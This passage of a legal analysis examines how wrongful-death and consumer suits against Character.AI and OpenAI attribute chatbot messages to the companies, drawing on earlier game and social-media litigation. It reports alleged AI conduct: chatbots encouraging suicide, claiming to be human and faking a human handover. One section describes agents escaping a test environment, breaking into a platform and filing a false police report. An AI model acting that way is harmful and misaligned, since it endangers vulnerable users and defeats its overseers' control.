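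Lawyers then applied the argument to whole platforms. They said that endless feeds, notifications and weak age checks had made a girl unable to stop looking at Instagram, rather than that Instagram had shown her harmful pictures. Thousands of families, along with school districts and states, brought such claims. The courts grouped the federal cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland and many of the California ones before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

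Posts and design are hard to separate, however, because an endless feed has no appeal without posts. In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She let the families sue over poor parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 protected the companies from defect claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. Judge Kuhl allowed negligence claims but rejected strict product liability.

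Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to stop the federal cases before trial. In August 2026 the judges ruled that they could not yet hear the appeal, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The ruling allowed the suits to continue, as Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026), but it did not settle whether Section 230 covers addictive design. The companies can raise the defence again after a trial.

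The new theory also changed the alleged intent. The families' lawyers said the companies had made their products addictive on purpose. A company may intend for children to spend more time on its app, but any depression that follows is a side effect.

### The verdict, the settlement and the school districts

The first case to reach a jury was tried in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent and to blame for her depression and anxiety. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, summarise the decision as a finding that the companies designed their platforms "to hook young users" without concern for their well-being.

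In 2026, a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The punitive damages were $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, and the suit accused the companies of failing to warn her about the risks (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

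To award punitive damages, the jurors had to find more than negligence, and they found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jurors could find malice without believing that anyone wanted Kaley to be ill. One juror said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it," according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health is complex and "cannot be linked to a single app". Both companies promised to appeal. A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

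A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In August, four states began a jury trial against Meta in Oakland. Less than ten days later, the company settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

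Meta also agreed to change its apps. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default night-time blocks, silent notifications during school hours and new parental controls. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that families could not base a defect claim on the absence of default time limits or night-time blocks. The states, which brought different claims and had a jury waiting, obtained both measures without a verdict on whether Meta had meant to addict anyone.

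The design theory has not worked for every plaintiff. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. The districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, had sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. An app affects a school indirectly, through the money the school spends on distressed pupils, so lawyers who sue for an injured child have a more direct claim.

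Legislators have also shifted their focus from content to design. California bars platforms from using algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children without parental consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a federal judge again refused to block that law in 2026, telling the companies that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech. The state lost in 2011 because it tried to restrict what a game showed, but it has so far avoided that result by regulating how platforms select and deliver posts.

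### What carries over to chatbots

Lawyers have already applied the design theory to chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that eight state suits filed against OpenAI in October 2026 echo the claims against Meta, including the charge that it manipulated users to increase engagement. A chatbot company can also reuse the older defences, saying that millions of people use its product safely, as the game makers did, and that mental illness has many causes, as Meta did. But three features of chatbots weaken the comparison with games and feeds.

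Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, so it is a weaker defense for a chatbot company than for a social network. Meta can attribute a cruel Instagram post to the stranger who wrote it, but OpenAI's own system composes ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI could still argue that the user's prompts and the people who wrote the training text contributed to a cruel message.

The same feature could make the First Amendment a stronger defense. The social media plaintiffs succeeded partly by avoiding the content of posts. A family suing over a chatbot will usually want to read the worst messages to the jury, and the more its case depends on those words, the more it resembles the Paducah parents' complaint about ideas and images. A lawyer can reduce the risk by focusing on memory, persona or missing safeguards, much as the social media lawyers focused on notifications, but it would be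 odd to describe Adam Raine's death without mentioning what ChatGPT's replies contained.

A chatbot writes each reply for a particular user, based on what that user has typed, whereas the makers of *Doom* sold the same game to everyone and had never heard of Carneal. In every case the Sixth Circuit located in which a defendant was liable for negligently creating a high risk of someone else's crime, the defendant had known that a particular person was dangerous. A user who describes a planned crime to a chatbot has supplied that kind of information, which the game companies lacked.

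In this respect a chatbot company is more like a bar, where someone can see that a customer has had too much, than a brewer, who never meets the drinker. The comparison does not help every family, because Kentucky's courts held bars responsible for foreseeable car crashes but not for a shooting by a drunken customer. That would be a bad precedent for the estate of Soelberg's mother. A bartender also sees the customer, while a chatbot company's employees may never read the conversation. If none of them does, a court has to decide whether the company knew what its computers had processed, or only whether it should have arranged to find out.

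A personal reply also affects the incitement test. The Paducah judges thought years of exposure to games was too gradual to count as imminent. Sewell Setzer received the message "Please do, my sweet king" on the night he died. That is imminent in the ordinary sense, but the test also requires a speaker who intended the result, and the company is the only speaker whose intent a court can examine.

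In the Paducah case, the parents could prove which games Carneal owned and argue that they had changed him gradually, but nobody could show the court which moment in which game had done it. Chatbot services keep transcripts, which usually give the exact wording, order and time of the messages, so a family can point to a single reply and say that it should never have appeared. But a transcript, like Carneal's game collection, doesn't show what the user would have done without the product.

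The transcript may also explain why people attribute more intent to chatbots than they did to games. Players of *Grand Theft Auto* had to infer the game's message about the police from its missions, while a parent reading a chat log finds first-person sentences addressed to her son, including expressions of love.

### Whether the alarm is a moral panic

Sociologists use "moral panic" for an episode in which the press, campaigners and officials exaggerate a threat to society's values and demand action against whoever seems to represent it. Media scholars often apply the term to games. Flow's *Wicked Games, Part 3* describes recurring cycles of "rupture, panic, and regulation" and finds that concern about children being corrupted is always present, though often implicit.

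Earlier attacks on new media are the best argument for seeing the chatbot cases as another overreaction. Fredric Wertham, the psychiatrist who led the campaign against comic books, told the Senate in 1954 that no home was secure while crime comics existed, and he thought even Superman harmed children's morals. Paul Smith, who later won the 2011 Supreme Court case for the game industry, told CBS News that each new medium suffers "almost a hysterical attack". He added that once people can sue because one reader or player turned to crime, "there is no stopping point".

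Press coverage of chatbots fits the pattern. Most of the articles that Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed concerned a death, and most blamed the AI system's behaviour. Hudon writes in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that more than 987 million people use chatbots. Among so many people, some will kill themselves after using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect. Reporters will hear about those deaths but not about the people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline.

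But the list of old scares is a biased sample, because it leaves out the alarms that proved right. Hudon gives the example of thalidomide, which individual reports linked to birth defects before formal studies confirmed the link. Bansal and Hendrix note that some commentators compared social media to tobacco after Meta's settlement, and few people now call the campaign against cigarettes a moral panic. A critic who compares chatbots to comic books because both worried parents still has to show that chatbots resemble comics more than cigarettes.

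Chatbots also differ from comics because they reply to their users, including those who write that they want to die. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025 and so admitted a problem with the product's behaviour, which Wertham never got a comics publisher to do. Smith's worry about where liability would stop is also less serious for chatbots, since a court could limit it to cases where the user had given the company's system clear signs of danger.

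The idea of a moral panic is most useful for explaining the volume and tone of the coverage, and perhaps which deaths attract it. It does not help a jury decide whether particular messages contributed to a particular death, because a complaint can be well founded even when the general fear is exaggerated. The general claim that chatbots make users more likely to harm themselves does resemble the dispute over games. Psychologists could narrow that dispute because they had followed thousands of players over time. Hudon writes that for chatbots there is still no reliable estimate of how often such harm occurs or whether it is increasing.

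## How complaints turn a chatbot's words into claims against a company

Fortune (2025) reported that Megan Garcia "blames the chatbot" for her son's death and "accuses Character.ai" of negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. In most lawsuits over chatbot deaths, the plaintiffs likewise blame the chatbot and accuse a company. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains a story followed by counts, which are separate legal claims. Everything in it is an allegation until the plaintiff proves it. The lawyers describe the chatbot in the story as befriending, coaching and isolating the user, then describe it in the counts as a product that people designed, tested and sold. They have to connect the two parts because only the people and companies in the counts can pay.

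### The chatbot as actor, the company as designer

Garcia's lawyers, led by Matthew Bergman and Meetali Jain, sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) are the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The lawyers use "C.AI" to mean the app and, at one point, the company and its founders together. They then write that Garcia wants to stop C.AI from harming other children as it harmed her son, which could be an accusation against either the program or the people. Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, is similarly ambiguous in a press release, referring to a "predatory AI chatbot" in one sentence and a "predatory product design" in another.

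Later complaints name the people behind the chatbots more directly. In September 2025, lawyers wrote that Character.AI's programmers "designed their product in a manner that would abuse and molest children" (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued in the same week. Their complaint begins with "invisible monsters" entering the family's home (NTD, *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter’s Suicide*). These monsters abuse the girl "via their meticulously designed LLM and AI products", so they must be the companies, not the chatbots a reader first pictures. Jane Doe made the same correction, from chatbot to company, in her Senate testimony.

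The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025 by the Raines' lawyers at the firm Edelson, says that ChatGPT "coached" Adam, "urged him" to keep his plans secret and "actively worked to displace" the people close to him. To hold OpenAI responsible for this conduct, the lawyers rely on a single phrase, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". If that is true, OpenAI is answerable for all of it. It is also the claim that most needs proof, because a program can produce text that its designers neither wanted nor expected.

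### Garcia's eleven counts

| Count | State of mind required | Main facts offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Strict product liability (warnings and design) | None, though the danger must be foreseeable | Safer designs were feasible, such as an adults-only app, parental controls or fewer human-like features |
| 3. Negligence per se | Depends on the statute; the lawyers allege knowing design | Sexual conversations with a minor |
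| 4–5. Negligence (warnings and design) | The company should have known of the danger | Google's earlier objections to similar technology |
| 6. Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Intent or recklessness, with outrageous conduct | The company launched without adequate safeguards and targeted children |
| 7, 8 and 11. Wrongful death, survival and loss of companionship | None of their own; they depend on the other counts | Sewell's decline after he began using the app, and his last conversation |
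| 9. Unjust enrichment | The company knew it was receiving a benefit | Subscription fees, and personal data used for training |
| 10. Deceptive and unfair trade practices | None; a reasonable consumer must be likely to be misled | Characters that claimed to be human or appeared as therapists |

The evidence about what the company knew comes mostly from the founders' time at Google. The lawyers cite press reports that Google refused to launch Meena, an earlier chatbot De Freitas had worked on, because it did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. Shazeer said after leaving that he had wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. The lawyers add that several sources warned both men against releasing such products, but they plead this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not yet have direct evidence.

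These facts fit a negligence claim well, since a careful company would take note when a former employer thinks a similar product unsafe. They are weaker evidence of knowledge, because Google's reported objections concerned an earlier system and the quoted reports do not mention suicide. To prove more, Garcia would need the company's internal records, which plaintiffs obtain through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

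The lawyers nevertheless allege intent or malice almost everywhere. At the end of both negligence counts, they call the company's conduct "intentional, fraudulent, willful, wanton, reckless, malicious, fraudulent [sic], oppressive". Negligence doesn't require any of this, but the lawyers also request punitive damages in the same sentence, and those require more than carelessness. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites product cases in which courts have awarded punitive damages, including some where a company knew of a danger and gave no warning, or intentionally sold a defectively designed product.

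Only the sixth count centres on intent or recklessness, and it takes up three short paragraphs of a 93-page complaint. Those paragraphs concern the launch, the missing safeguards and the use of children's data. The count had to rest on what people had done, even though the most shocking part of the story was what the chatbot wrote to Sewell. A judge dismissed the count in May 2025 because the defendants' own alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

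The judge let the negligence and product claims continue. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her as noting that Garcia's allegations concerned both "the content" and "the design choices" of the app. Garcia's lawyers then strengthened the design allegations. MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025) reports that their amended complaint of July 2025 gave more detail about how the app works and how Google had allegedly helped.

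### Raine's seven counts

The Raines sued OpenAI's companies, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

| Count | State of mind required | Main facts offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict liability, design defect | None | ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text but kept talking about suicide |
| 2. Strict liability, failure to warn | None, but the danger must have been known or knowable | Safeguards weaken in long conversations |
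| 3. Negligence, design | Lack of reasonable care | OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week |
| 4. Negligence, failure to warn | Lack of reasonable care | Altman said that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist and "we haven't figured that out yet" |
| 5. Unfair competition | Depends on the law broken; "deliberately" for assisted suicide | Replies that encouraged Adam; therapy without a licence |
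| 6. Wrongful death | None of its own | The facts behind the other counts |
| 7. Survival action, for what Adam suffered before he died | None of its own | The same facts |

In both negligence counts, the lawyers also allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, the standard for malice that jurors in the Los Angeles social media trial applied to Meta and Google. They support this allegation with OpenAI's written instructions to its model, the company's testing, and its monitoring of Adam's messages. The instructions are the strongest link between the complaint's story and its counts.

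OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. Altman has said it shows "how we intend for the model to behave". The lawyers liken it to a "biological imperative" that supplies the "motivations" behind everything ChatGPT does. In effect, they attribute a motive to the chatbot and trace it to a text that people wrote.

The lawyers trace three versions of OpenAI's rules. Guidelines from July 2022 required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give distressed users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them under a heading about taking extra care. The lawyers compare Adam's log with these rules, and in their reading, ChatGPT's replies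 to his suicidal messages acknowledged the feeling, reassured him and then invited him to keep talking.

The match is striking, but the lawyers overstate the change. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on "any discussion of suicide", but the text they quote is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The newer versions also instructed the model to encourage users to seek support and to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version said that it must not encourage self-harm. A reply that encouraged suicide therefore broke OpenAI's written rules. The lawyers answer that the rules contradicted one another, since a model that must never leave the conversation cannot reliably avoid making it worse. That is a good argument for negligence but poor evidence that OpenAI wanted such replies, especially given the safety employee's account that experts had favoured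 continued dialogue.

The 2025 version includes a more damaging acknowledgement that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", with self-harm instructions as an example. Whoever wrote that knew of the risk, which points towards recklessness.

According to the lawyers, Altman learned that Google would present a new model on May 14, 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13 and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. An employee later said, "We basically failed at the process." But GPT-4o had been on the market for eleven months when Adam died, and the lawyers' own figures suggest that longer testing might not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in tests that used one harmful question at a time. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges, the score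 fell to 73.5%. More weeks of single-question tests would have kept producing perfect scores. OpenAI needed a different test, so the test's design is a better ground for a negligence claim than the rush.

The lawyers also quote OpenAI's concession that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI wrote that about the sycophantic update of late April 2025, which came after Adam died on April 11. The concession may help plaintiffs who used the update, but for the Raines it shows at most that the company had trouble controlling this tendency.

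The fifth count, brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, comes closest to what the parents say happened. The law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The lawyers argue that OpenAI's practices violated the state's law against assisting suicide, because "every therapist, teacher, and human being" would face prosecution for the same conduct. But under this count the Raines can win only a refund of Adam's subscription fees and a court order changing how ChatGPT works. Damages for his death depend on the product and negligence claims.

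Other lawyers have reused the structure. The seven counts in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) have the same titles as the Raines' counts. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), whose plaintiff is a living user, Jain and her colleagues drop the death claims and add one for negligent undertaking. This theory applies when someone takes on protecting another person and does it badly, so a company's safety features can make it liable.

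### Assisted suicide as a negligence claim

Under California Penal Code section 401(a), a person who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. Several families have relied on this law in civil suits through a doctrine called negligence per se. Normally a jury decides what a reasonable company would have done. But if the company broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm, California courts presume it was careless, and the company has to rebut the presumption.

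The Volokh Conspiracy post *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the families who use the theory. They are the relatives of four people who died: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). The Shamblins also allege manslaughter. The Raines cite section 401(a) only in their unfair-competition count.

Negligence appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to prove that anyone meant harm, but this theory relies on section 401(a), which applies to a person who acts "deliberately". A company counts as a person, but the encouragement came from ChatGPT, and no employee typed it. According to Ayanian's account of the complaint, Shamblin indicated on the morning he died that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT's reply included "you did good".

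The Shamblins' lawyers use ChatGPT's design to connect its words to OpenAI's intent. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that OpenAI deliberately aided suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users, to validate and romanticise their thinking, and to display a message about handing the user over to a human when no human was there.

Whether this argument works depends on what "deliberately" applies to. If a defendant must mean to encourage a suicide, a decision to keep users talking is not enough, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car when he set fire to his garage. If deliberately choosing a design that encourages suicidal people is enough, the families have a case if they can show that OpenAI chose validation and not merely friendliness. The false handover could be the most useful of the three allegations. If an employee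 wrote that message for display, a person made a false statement to people in danger. If the model invented it, the lawyers must still attribute the machine's words to the company.

The families also plead ordinary negligence, so they can lose the argument about section 401(a) and still win.

### The coordinated California cases

These lawsuits now belong to a larger proceeding. In November 2025, two law firms that had filed seven of them asked for a single judge to manage those seven and the Raines' case. Their petition lists the features that all eight plaintiffs blame: a memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation and constant availability. The wording is almost identical to a passage in the Raines' complaint, which one of the firms had helped to draft. Although the eight people had very different conversations with ChatGPT, they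 all used the same model from the same company, so focusing on its design lets the lawyers question the same witnesses once for all the cases. The firms expected to question at least 20 company employees.

OpenAI supported the petition to coordinate the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in the case over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve cases, now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. He paused the cases until a coordination judge took over and barred challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The group has continued to grow. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October 2026, including Charbel Habib's, and Bernard and Hendrix report that they expect these to join. On December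 1, KQED described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The Soelberg case fits the shared theory least well. His mother did not kill herself, so her estate cannot rely on section 401(a), and another person's crime came between ChatGPT's replies and her death. The suits over the Florida State University shooting face the same obstacle. However, under the design theory, a product can be defective because it endangers people near the user, and the estate does not have to defend anything the mother typed.

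### Deception about safety

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

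The states describe the same kinds of harm as the families do, including encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, along with bad medical and tax advice. They use these examples to argue that OpenAI's assurances were false. They allege a façade that included the company's non-profit status, an unkept promise of computing power for safety research, and app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

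When a state sues OpenAI over its safety claims, most of the difficulty with attribution disappears, because people at the company wrote those claims. The state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant what ChatGPT wrote to a teenager, or that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The test for deception can also require little proof of intent. Under Florida's law, as Garcia's lawyers describe it in their tenth count, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. But the theory fits the parents' grievance less closely. A finding that OpenAI exaggerated its product's safety would not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the death of the Raines' son, and any penalty would ordinarily go to the state.

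The states cite whistleblowers who say that OpenAI knew of the dangers and released one model after another without enough testing. Families use such evidence to support claims of negligence or malice, while in the states' claims it suggests that the people who promised safety had reason to doubt it.

### Lack of control as the wrong itself

The states also complain about "rogue" agents, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026, goes much further. Four advocacy groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. No bereaved family is involved. The groups want an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, under the same Unfair Competition Law that the Raines used.

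The groups begin with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. Other examples include an attempt on a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote data that the state of Georgia kept behind a paywall. The groups present these as "loss of control" events, in which models acted without human intervention. On this theory, the wrong is building and running systems that nobody can reliably control.

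The groups cite statements by the companies and their executives instead of a design document. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In the week the groups sued, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and carry on regardless. That describes recklessness, so the groups need not show that anyone intended a break-in.

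These statements are strong evidence that a company knew of a general danger. They are weaker evidence that it foresaw a false tip to the police, and warning about the distant future is different from knowing that a present product is unsafe. The advocacy groups also face a threshold problem that the Raines do not, because they have to find a loss of their own. California lets private plaintiffs use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, which explains why the Raines mention Adam's monthly subscription.

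### The companies' answers

In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms of use, that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. A company can also argue that none of its staff knew about the user. Each defence is stronger against some legal theories than others.

The Raines' lawyers anticipated the argument that Adam misused ChatGPT. They wrote that his death was "not the result of misuse or chance" and that he used ChatGPT in a reasonably foreseeable way. They have good evidence that OpenAI foresaw this use, because the company had written instructions for what the model should do when users talked about suicide. The lawyers also quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week who had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide still died by suicide. He wasn't estimating how many deaths ChatGPT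 caused, but the figure shows that he knew such conversations were common.

The terms of use are also a weaker defence when the user is a child, because minors can usually cancel contracts. Garcia's lawyers state in the complaint that she cancels any agreement Sewell made with Character.AI. The defence hardly applies to the states' claims, since a user's conduct doesn't affect whether an advertisement is true.

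The argument that a user was already ill is mainly about causation, and it is the most serious one for families. The Raines' complaint includes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Garcia's lawyers instead stress that Sewell declined rapidly after he began using the app, but that decline may still have had another cause.

Some plaintiffs now make their existing illness central to their case. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. Because he was already ill, he can claim only that ChatGPT worsened a known illness after his own messages had shown signs of it. That concedes part of the company's argument about causation but strengthens his argument that the harm was foreseeable.

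A hundred referrals to help are hard to reconcile with a company deliberately encouraging suicide, so they are a good answer to the section 401(a) claim. They are a weaker answer to a design claim. The Raines' lawyers argue that such messages gave a "false impression of safety" while the conversation continued. Each referral also suggests that the software had detected a danger, which helps the family show that a stronger response was possible.

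OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The lawyers treat these flags as OpenAI's "actual knowledge", which is their reply to a possible defense that no employee read the messages. They attribute the software's detections to the company, just as they attribute the chatbot's words to it. A judge might accept this more readily for the detections than for the words, since OpenAI built the software to detect such messages on its behalf.

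The records also show that on the night Adam died, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the moderation software rated its self-harm risk at 0%. The rating helps OpenAI on this point because, although it is strong evidence that the filter was bad, it is weak evidence that the company knew what was about to happen.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI published a post on its safeguards the day the Raines first sued. The post acknowledged that these "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines' lawyers quoted this in their amended complaint as an admission of what OpenAI knew about its product in general. But OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", and the family still has to show that it knew before April 2025.

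### Whether calling the machine autonomous helps

Calling a chatbot "autonomous" helps plaintiffs if it means that the chatbot acts independently of its user, but could hurt their case if it means that the chatbot acts independently of its maker.

The misuse defence is weaker if ChatGPT raised subjects, made offers and continued conversations without being asked, because Adam was then not simply using a tool against its instructions. A chatbot's independence from its users also helps a plaintiff get around Section 230. Garcia's lawyers wrote that her claims arise from "C.AI's own activities, not the activities of third parties". The vignette experiments offer some support for presenting the chatbot as an actor. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, the user's causation rating fell most and the developer's roughly matched the AI's. Jurors who see the chatbot as an actor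 may therefore blame the victim less without excusing the company, although nobody has tested this with a story about suicide.

A chatbot's independence from its maker affects each count differently. It is mostly irrelevant to strict liability, because a product that behaves unpredictably can be defective whatever its makers wanted. It can help a negligence claim if the plaintiff shows that the company knew about the unpredictability before release, as the advocacy groups argue, but the company may respond that nobody could have foreseen the particular reply. It seriously weakens any claim that requires a deliberate act, because the more independently the chatbot acted, the less its reply reflects a decision by anyone at OpenAI, and section 401(a) punishes only a person who acts deliberately.

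The Raines' claim that ChatGPT did what its designers built it to do is hard to reconcile with the advocacy groups' claim that the designers cannot make their systems do what they intend. An OpenAI lawyer could quote the groups' complaint to the Raines' jury as a reason to doubt that anyone designed the replies Adam received. The Raines' lawyers could answer that a company that cannot predict its product's replies should not have told it to stay in conversations about suicide. That answer would support a claim of negligence and perhaps recklessness, but the lawyers would be giving up the claim that OpenAI meant to encourage Adam.

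## What judges have decided about product, speech and state of mind

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered several of these theories in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google had asked her to dismiss the whole case over Sewell Setzer's death. She let all but one of Megan Garcia's claims continue. As in the Paducah case, the judge had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so Conway did not decide whether a chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

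### Why the app counted as a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts follow section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. That section gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. In new kinds of cases, Florida's highest court considers the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have done.

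Conway found decisions on both sides. Judges had generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products, as in the Paducah case and in a Connecticut case where a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. But some judges had allowed claims about how software worked. In Florida, a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that a defect in Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A state trial judge ruled in 2022 that the app was a product, because the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed.

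Garcia complained about both the content, meaning the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and the app's design. The design complaints Conway listed were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She held that Character.AI was a product only "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers described the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product, a question Conway did not decide.

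She connected the two kinds of complaint by writing that the "harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning lets a family show a jury the messages while suing over the app. How well it works depends on the defect. A reliable age check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app, but a button for reporting problems might have changed nothing, because Sewell valued the conversations.

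The characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify as design or content. Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed an ellipsis as if typing and often insisted that they were real people. Unlike the ellipsis, which is a feature of the screen, "Uhm" is part of a message. Conway counted the mannerisms as design because Garcia alleged that the company had programmed the characters to use them. The same reasoning could cover much of what a chatbot writes and leave a defendant little to call content. If a company trains its model to be affectionate, for example, the affection would also be a design choice.

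Garcia's claim that Google had supplied a defective component also rested on these mannerisms. She alleged that they led Sewell to "ascribe too much meaning" to text that no character was accountable for. The phrase came from Google employees, who had worried that people naturally read words as a message that someone intended and is responsible for. On this theory, the defect is that the product makes users see a mind that isn't there. Garcia can therefore describe her son's relationship with a character in the strongest terms without having to argue that the character had intentions.

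### What the defendants knew or intended

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's maker. That claim requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing, and recklessness in not knowing is not enough. Garcia alleged that Character.AI grew out of LaMDA, a language model its founders had worked on at Google, and that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of such models. Conway found that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective.

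That is a generous inference, because a company can know about risks in its own model without knowing about defects in another company's later product. The law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence of any corrective measures Google had taken at this stage of the case.

The negligence claims required that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law requires a hospital, for example, to protect a patient in its custody from suicide, but the defendants did not have custody of Sewell. Conway relied instead on a broader rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. She found that releasing Character.AI had created such a risk. The Paducah judges had asked more narrowly whether game makers could foresee that a player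 would shoot his classmates.

One negligence claim did depend on intent, because it relied on a Florida law against intentionally simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Neither side had argued in detail whether the characters' messages amounted to simulated sexual activity, so Conway let the claim continue. She did not discuss whose intention would count, although no employee had typed the messages.

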